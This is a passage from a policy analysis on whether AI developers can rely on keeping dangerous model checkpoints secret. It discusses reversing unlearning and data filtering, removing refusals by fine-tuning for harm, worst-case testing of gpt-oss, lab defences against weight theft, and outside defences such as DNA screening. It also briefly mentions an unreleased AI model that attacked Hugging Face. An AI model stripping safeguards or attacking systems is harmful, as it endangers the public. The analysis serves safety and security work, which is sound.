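Rosati and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on the resistance reported for the Deep Ignorance models, which were trained on filtered data. After 293 training steps, the filtered model originally scored 58.5% on the questions used to train it. They raised this to 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model, without first teaching it anything more or changing its behaviour. They concluded that filtering may provide little or no resistance.

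That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. On questions kept out of the training, the filtered model still scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one, although three runs of each are too few to be sure of the difference. The attacks were also much shorter than the 10,000-step ones in the original study. A filtered model still lacks the filtered knowledge when it is released, so an attacker has to find material to teach it. But a developer can't count on the tenfold advantage seen in the original experiments.

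### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to investigate why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it further to imitate a model that had never seen Korean. This student matched its teacher's behaviour almost perfectly, but when the researchers taught both models Korean, the student learned it much faster than the teacher. A new student that started from random weights and imitated the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher.

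A model can behave as if it had never learned something while its weights still make relearning easy. Lee and colleagues strengthened ordinary unlearning by suppressing the unwanted ability in a teacher model, then training a student model from random weights to imitate it. The student copies the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights. In some tests, the student resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

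Training a new student takes a lot of compute, so they also tried partly scrambling the teacher's weights and repairing the damage through imitation. At its strongest, this matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering means checking all of it.

Those results come from small models that had to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. The gains were less clear when a model with 2 billion weights was tested on questions related to biological weapons and hacking. It relearned more slowly, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. A large developer could use far more. Many developers already use distillation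 to make cheaper versions of their models, so adding an unlearning step first might add little to their costs.

### The checkpoint from before hardening

These methods all start from a model that has the dangerous ability, and hardening changes only the new copy. Tamirisa and colleagues mention that a safeguarded model often comes from an underlying model without safeguards. A developer that hardens its own model before release will still have the unhardened checkpoint unless the developer deletes it. If that checkpoint leaks, even perfect hardening offers no protection. Distillation has the same weakness, because the original model keeps everything the student never learned.

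Suppose that b is the chance that somebody breaks the hardening, e is the chance that an earlier checkpoint leaks, and the two are independent. Then

chance that a dangerous version gets out = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − e)

As an illustration with invented numbers, if e is 10% and b is 50%, the chance is 55%. Even unbreakable hardening would only reduce it to 10%. Outsiders can estimate b by attacking the released model, but they have to rely on the developer for information about e.

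A safety claim based on hardening therefore fails the publication test, however good the hardening is. The developer could delete the earlier checkpoint and every other dangerous one from the same run. But if somebody then broke the hardening, the developer would have no checkpoint on which to try a better method. It would also have no original for checking what the hardening removed. Most developers would probably keep a copy, so their safety claim would depend on keeping that copy secret.

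### Testing the model without its refusals

A developer can avoid this dependence by releasing a model only if it would be acceptably safe with its refusals removed. In the formula given at the start, this means setting the compliance rate to 100% and checking whether the model's remaining ability is tolerable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends requiring such tests, with the model deliberately fine-tuned for harm, before any open-weight release.

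The best-documented example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

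Wallace and colleagues used two standards: OpenAI's "High" threshold, and how much the release would add to what people could already do with existing models. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High.

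| Compared with | How the altered gpt-oss performed |
|---|---|
| o3, biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in tests with SecureBio |
| Open-weight models, biology | Generally the strongest, but often by little; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model in tests with SecureBio |
| Human experts, biology | Better on long written questions about biological threats, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures |
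| o3, hacking | About equal, and below the High threshold |

The tests also show why a developer shouldn't judge an open-weight model by how the released version behaves. On the long written questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts.

OpenAI asked the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and clarified its assumptions about what an attack would cost.

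Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm, so their comparison underestimates how dangerous those models could become. This bias works against OpenAI's own conclusion, because it makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

A more serious problem is that the tests show what one team could get out of the model in 2025, but the weights will remain available as attackers find better methods and connect the model to better tools. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question which modifications a developer should test to estimate the worst case. They also knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

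Worst-case testing creates extra checkpoints. If the model passes, a leak of these checkpoints wouldn't invalidate the safety claim, because the claim is that even they are acceptably safe. If the model fails, the developer must guard or delete a checkpoint that has been shown to be dangerous.

### Why this option disappears as models improve

A release rule based on worst-case tests works only while models pass them. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology when it tested gpt-oss. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 would also fail, because of the help it can give with known weapons. Neither company could publish the weights of such a model and honestly claim that it would be harmless without refusals. Fine-tuning it for harm first would hardly be necessary, because it is already too capable.

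The second standard, comparison with existing open-weight models, can stay easy to meet for longer. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. The argument is reasonable for a single release but becomes risky when every developer uses it. If each new model may be three points more dangerous than the best one available, ten releases can add 30 points even though no single release adds much.

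The comparison can also change quickly. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and their results strengthened the case that gpt-oss would add little risk. A developer that relies on this argument lets its least cautious competitor decide how much risk is acceptable.

If a model fails the absolute test, its developer can keep the weights private or try to make the model less capable of harm. Filtering might do that for some subjects, but a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software would probably be much less valuable without that ability. So for the most capable models, worst-case testing can show that a developer is relying on secrecy, but it doesn't provide a way to end that reliance.

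### Defences that work whoever has the weights

The remaining safeguards are outside the model. Making a virus from a design usually requires DNA, and breaking into a computer requires a flaw that its owner hasn't fixed. DNA suppliers and software companies can block some of these attacks without knowing which model the attacker used or whether its weights were stolen.

Many suppliers of synthetic DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have followed a common screening procedure since 2009. Screening can be updated when a new threat appears. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several biosecurity organisations reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that screening software often missed. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an update,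 and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to still work. The researchers tested this on computers, without making any of the proteins.

Screening is far less dependable when suppliers apply it badly or not at all. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. An attacker needs only one supplier to make a mistake. If ten suppliers each independently caught 95% of dangerous orders, someone who tried all ten would have a 40% chance of getting one through. Suppliers could reduce that chance by warning one another about suspicious customers. These tests measure how often screening catches an order, but they can't show how many attacks it has prevented, because biological attacks are rare and would-be attackers who give up rarely say so.

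The evidence for software updates is more direct. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and kept secret. Like leaked weights, the tool could not be recalled, but Microsoft had released an update fixing the underlying flaw a month earlier. When the WannaCry attack used the tool in May, it spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted about a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had been running Windows systems that were out of date or no longer supported. The update protected machines from that method of spreading, even though the attackers had the tool.

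WannaCry also shows that defence depends on people installing the fix, which many still hadn't done after two months. A capable AI model makes this harder because it may find many flaws at once, including some in equipment that nobody maintains. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, at least lets them start sooner. Developers of open-weight models can do something similar by widening access in stages, which Casper and colleagues recommend to discover unexpected misuse while developers can still change the release.

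## When relying on a secret checkpoint is defensible

DNA screening and software updates stop only some attacks, and nobody has found a way to make refusals permanent, so developers of the most capable models still depend on secrecy. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. A safety claim should survive anything an attacker may plausibly learn.
2. Secrets like this tend to get out within the time they have to last.
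3. Nobody can undo a leak.
4. The harm that follows could be grave.

Together, these premises suggest that a developer shouldn't base a safety claim on keeping a checkpoint secret. But each premise faces a serious objection, and the answers to these objections depend on which checkpoint the developer keeps secret.

### Every secure system has a secret

Taken literally, the first premise implies that almost all security systems are unsafe. A bank that published its keys would soon be robbed, but nobody calls its vault unsafe for that reason. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, gives the example of root certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. One of their private keys could be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The authorities routinely keep these keys safe, and people all over the world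 depend on them to shop and send email.

Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority that fails, but a developer has no equivalent step to take after a checkpoint leaks. In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers ended the problem by dropping DigiNotar within days of finding out, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

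Hall, Mundahl and Park object to obscurity as the main protection, not to its use as one measure among many. A similar, narrower version of the first premise is reasonable, namely that a safety claim shouldn't depend mainly on a secret the developer can't replace. Under that version, a developer may count a secret checkpoint as one support among several, provided the others would still provide some protection after a leak. DNA screening would, but refusals and server filters wouldn't.

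### A few guarded sites

Most of the evidence that technical secrets leak comes from products that people bought and took apart. A lab keeps its checkpoints in far fewer places, and the public record contains no clear case of anyone stealing a leading lab's flagship model.

Brundage thinks labs could do better still. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he responded to people he calls "security doomers", who believe that state hackers will get the weights whatever labs do, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes a good deal to them, since Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's heavily protected uranium plant at Natanz in an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

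He is optimistic mainly because models are so large. A model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to handle the file, since even the lab's own researchers can usually just send it prompts. A lab could therefore design a data centre that lets prompts and answers through but not weights. In Brundage's sketch, several people must approve any transfer of weights, equipment at both ends of every cable passes only expected kinds of data, and well-funded testers repeatedly try to break in.

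With a limit of 100 kilobytes per second on outgoing data, copying two terabytes would take about 230 days, and open-weight models might have caught up by then. A compressed copy or a second route out would shorten the copying time.

Brundage also points out that nobody has ever attacked New York with a stolen nuclear weapon, because governments guard their weapons well. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a warhead's owner can count the stock and notice a theft, whereas someone who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place. The design of the atomic bomb is a closer match, and the Manhattan Project failed to keep it secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in June 1945, before the first test. The Soviet Union still needed four years and a supply of plutonium to build one, but someone who copies a checkpoint already has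 a working model and needs only the chips to run it.

Brundage was also describing what labs could build rather than what they had. He thought the security that companies could afford on their own would not stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing the powerful systems that were coming soon. He also thought confidential computing did not yet work for production-size models. A company that halved its research speed for security would be overtaken by competitors only a few months behind, so he wanted governments to help pay for shared tools.

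Secrets in a lab therefore probably last longer than secrets in a bus card, but nobody has shown that they would last for years against a determined state. At an invented leak rate of 5% a year, for example, the chance of a leak is about 2.5% over six months and 40% over ten years. The second premise is therefore much stronger for a checkpoint that has to stay secret for ten years than for one that has to stay secret for six months.

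### Open models catch up

The third premise is true as it stands. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The objection is that a leak matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model.

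That now happens quickly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Epoch AI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with indexes of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only hacking.

| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
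|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | Four months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A checkpoint has to stay secret for longer than these figures suggest. Raschka counts from the day the public could first use each closed model, but its developer had the weights before that. The full period is

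time the secret must last = time from the first dangerous checkpoint to release + time for open-weight models to catch up

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model whose score it matched. If Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Fable 5.1 three months before release (an invented figure), it had to keep that version secret for about five months instead of two. When a lab never releases a model, outsiders can't tell when open-weight models have caught up with it.

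Average ability is also a poor guide to any particular danger. An open-weight model might equal a closed one at programming but know much less about pathogens, especially if its developer filtered the training data. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had shown. Even if open-weight models catch up, that does not reverse any harm done in the meantime. If someone used a leaked model to start an epidemic in the second month, it would not end when an equivalent open-weight model came out in the sixth.

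The length of the gap also depends on other people's decisions. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so the least cautious developer largely decides when a secret expires. Governments could also lengthen the gap. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An effective ban would have made existing secrets last longer, but labs would also have had to guard them for longer.

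### How much harm a leak would add

Even a leak that sounds alarming might change little, because the public already has very capable models. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by only three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such models.

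They added that this was no evidence of safety, since the models were improving quickly and nobody was systematically checking whether they had crossed dangerous thresholds before release. Serious harm short of catastrophe has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and nobody can withdraw them.

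A leak matters to the extent that the leaked model can do more than models already available. A developer can test this, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. The fourth premise is true of some models, probably including Mythos 5.1, and false of others, so a developer needs to know which kind it has before deciding whether secrecy matters. Özcan and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to releases, basing how open each model should be on its demonstrated safety.

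### Buying time when nothing else works

Secrecy can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have anything similar. Software companies can use that time better than vaccine makers can.

For some abilities, a developer also has no other working safeguard. For example, filtering, hardening and worst-case tests offer little protection against a model that is very good at hacking, so once it exists, its developer can only delete the weights or keep them secret.

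However, the developer first had to decide to train the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. For the second group, the lack of any other safeguard is a reason not to train the model.

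An internal-only policy would make secrecy far more important, because the aligned model would be secret along with every earlier checkpoint, and the public would have no version to test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models. The remark was about finished models, but it applies equally to stored checkpoints. Secrecy helps only against outsiders who would misuse the weights, and the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July did its damage without anyone stealing it.

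### What secrecy costs

Outside researchers can't study a checkpoint they don't have, and projects that publish their checkpoints show how much researchers can learn from them. The models in *Pythia* (2023), from EleutherAI, were all trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data used up to that point. *OLMo* (2024), on an early forerunner of Olmo 3, announced more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps, along with tools for looking up the training data at each step. When an ability is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, a researcher can examine the data used between them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits such releases with a crucial role in research on how training progresses, how models acquire concepts and what they memorise.

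Researchers can also run experiments on published checkpoints. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes 386 saved training states, and anyone can resume training from any of them. A researcher could restart twice from the same point, change the data the second time and compare the results. *Apertus 1.5* offers separate downloads for the base model and for each later training stage, so outsiders can measure how each stage changed the model's refusals. Only the developer can do this for a closed model.

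Hiding a model's training history can also mislead people about the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues explain that if a model's earlier training included a test's questions, rewarding it for the wrong things can raise its score on that test as much as rewarding correct answers. A researcher who can't see the earlier training might wrongly credit a new training method for the improvement.

Published models make up for some of what frontier labs withhold. A lab could even use them to learn when dangerous knowledge tends to appear during training, and so which of its own checkpoints to guard. But the Apertus team acknowledges that fully open models still perform worse than other open-weight models, so findings from fully open models may not hold for the most concerning abilities.

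Releasing only the early checkpoints of a frontier model is a risky compromise, even though the model has learned less at that point. A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining would save a competitor about half the computing needed for pretraining, and the competitor could then skip safety training altogether.

Advocates of open weights say that withholding them harms more than research. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. They argue that people can own such models, adapt them and keep using them whatever a supplier decides. This is a good argument for releasing finished models, and often base models, but it gives little reason to release a helpful-only version of a dangerous model, which none of these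 users needs.

Controlled access lets the public learn some of what secrecy would otherwise hide. AISI tests closed models through interfaces that developers control. The public can then read in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, without anyone publishing weights. Testers who only send prompts can more easily find out how dangerous a model is than why it is dangerous, and AISI notes that some safety research requires the weights. The developer also decides who gets access and for how long, so the public has to trust a small group of testers that the company has approved.

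### Five conditions

A developer should first ask whether it needs the checkpoint, since deleting it ends the problem. If the developer does need it, and a safety claim depends on keeping it secret, the objections to the four premises suggest five conditions for relying on that secrecy.

The first condition is a stated time limit, because a secret that only has to last for months is much easier to defend than one that has to last indefinitely. The limit could be an event, such as the release of an open-weight model that, with its refusals removed, gives as much help with known pathogens as the secret checkpoint. It also needs a date, because otherwise a company could rely on the secret forever by saying that the event hadn't happened yet. If the date arrives first, the company should have to justify an extension to somebody outside it.

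There should also be few copies, and the developer should know where all of them are. These include backups, partners' copies and any other checkpoint that a thief could easily turn into the dangerous one.

Third, the developer needs evidence that it would notice a loss. It can stage thefts of harmless files, and it can review any traffic that doesn't match an expected pattern, as Brundage suggests. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and a developer could also run these on suspicious models that turn up online. The tests would help identify a copy that somebody had posted, but not one that a government had kept private.

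The fourth condition is a plan for exposure. Hall, Mundahl and Park describe how security engineers gradually learned to plan in detail for the failures that happen despite every precaution. The plan should list who will warn governments, gene-synthesis companies and software makers, what each recipient can do with the warning, and which safety claims the company will withdraw. If nobody can think of a step that would reduce the harm, the safety claim depends entirely on the secret, and there is a good case for letting a government, and not only the company, decide whether the checkpoint should exist.

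Finally, the developer shouldn't present secrecy as a guarantee. Saying "The public cannot get this model's help with weapons" makes the protection sound permanent. It would be more honest to say, "The public cannot get help with weapons from our model unless a copy of the weights leaks. We put the chance of that at 3% by the end of 2027, when we expect other models to offer similar help." The 3% is only an illustration, and a real estimate would be rough, but outsiders could ask how the developer reached it and dispute it.

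A developer could meet all five conditions and still be taking too great a risk. The conditions make the reliance visible and keep it small, but they don't determine how large a chance of disaster is acceptable.

### Five cases

| Checkpoint | Main difficulty | Is relying on its secrecy defensible? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab's helpful-only model | The deployed model is nearly as dangerous if stolen | For a limited time, alongside outside defences |
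| A base model withheld behind an open release | Attackers can use the released model instead | No, because it adds almost no protection |
| An old base model that open-weight models have overtaken | The secret has little left to protect | No, because the time limit has passed |
| The earlier checkpoint of a hardened release | It has to stay secret for as long as the hardening matters | Only with one or two offline copies, and deletion is safer |
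| A helpful-only model lent to evaluators | More people can reach it | Yes, if they never receive the file |

A frontier lab can limit its helpful-only model to a few copies. But a thief who stole the deployed model could remove its refusals, so the deployed copies are nearly as dangerous, and there are many more of them. Protecting the helpful-only model achieves little unless the lab protects the deployed weights just as well.

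Labs already meet part of the fifth condition. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4, it named the attackers it expected to stop and those it did not. To set a time limit, it would also have to state how long it expected that security to be enough. Secrecy is a defensible safeguard against Mythos 5.1's help with known weapons for a matter of months, if gene-synthesis companies are screening orders in the meantime and Anthropic has a plan for warning them. It would not be defensible to promise to keep the weights from every state indefinitely.

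Withholding the base model of an ordinary open release, such as Qwen 3 32B, does almost nothing against misuse, because attackers can remove the released model's refusals instead. It also stops researchers from checking attempts, such as Morris's, to recreate a base model. A developer whose release has passed worst-case tests could run the same tests on the base model and publish it if it passes too.

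Open-weight models have overtaken GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has kept secret. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. A leak of GPT-4's base model would now add little to what the public can do, and any safety claim that still relied on its secrecy would be out of date. The EU's Code of Practice similarly exempts models once a more capable one can be downloaded.

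Publishing such a model would still require some checks. OpenAI filtered weapons-related material out of the training data for gpt-oss, so GPT-4's base model might contain dangerous information that a more capable open-weight model lacks. The weights might also reveal private information from the training data, a risk that Hall, Mundahl and Park raise. If the checks find either problem, OpenAI would do better to delete the base model or withhold it for that specific reason than to keep treating it as a frontier secret.

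The checkpoint from before a release was hardened must stay secret for as long as the hardening protects something people can't get elsewhere, which could be years. Keeping it secret is easier because nobody needs to run it often, so one or two offline copies are enough. At present the hardening is likely to fail before the secrecy does, since attackers can work on the released model on their own computers. Better hardening would make the stored checkpoint the more attractive target and reduce the developer's need for it in repairs, so the case for deleting it would grow. A developer that filters its data from the first step doesn't face this choice.

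Relying on a secret checkpoint is easiest to defend when the developer gives evaluators access to a helpful-only model but keeps the weights. The tests have an end date, and the developer can log every prompt and shut out an intruder, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Researchers who need to examine the weights could run their own programs on the developer's machines.

A government tester may still have a good reason to want its own copy. A developer that can see every prompt learns what the testers are looking for, and could train its next model to do well on that. But the tester's copy needs the same protection as the developer's for as long as the model remains dangerous. The developer can't easily verify that the tester has deleted its copy, so it should assume the copy is permanent.
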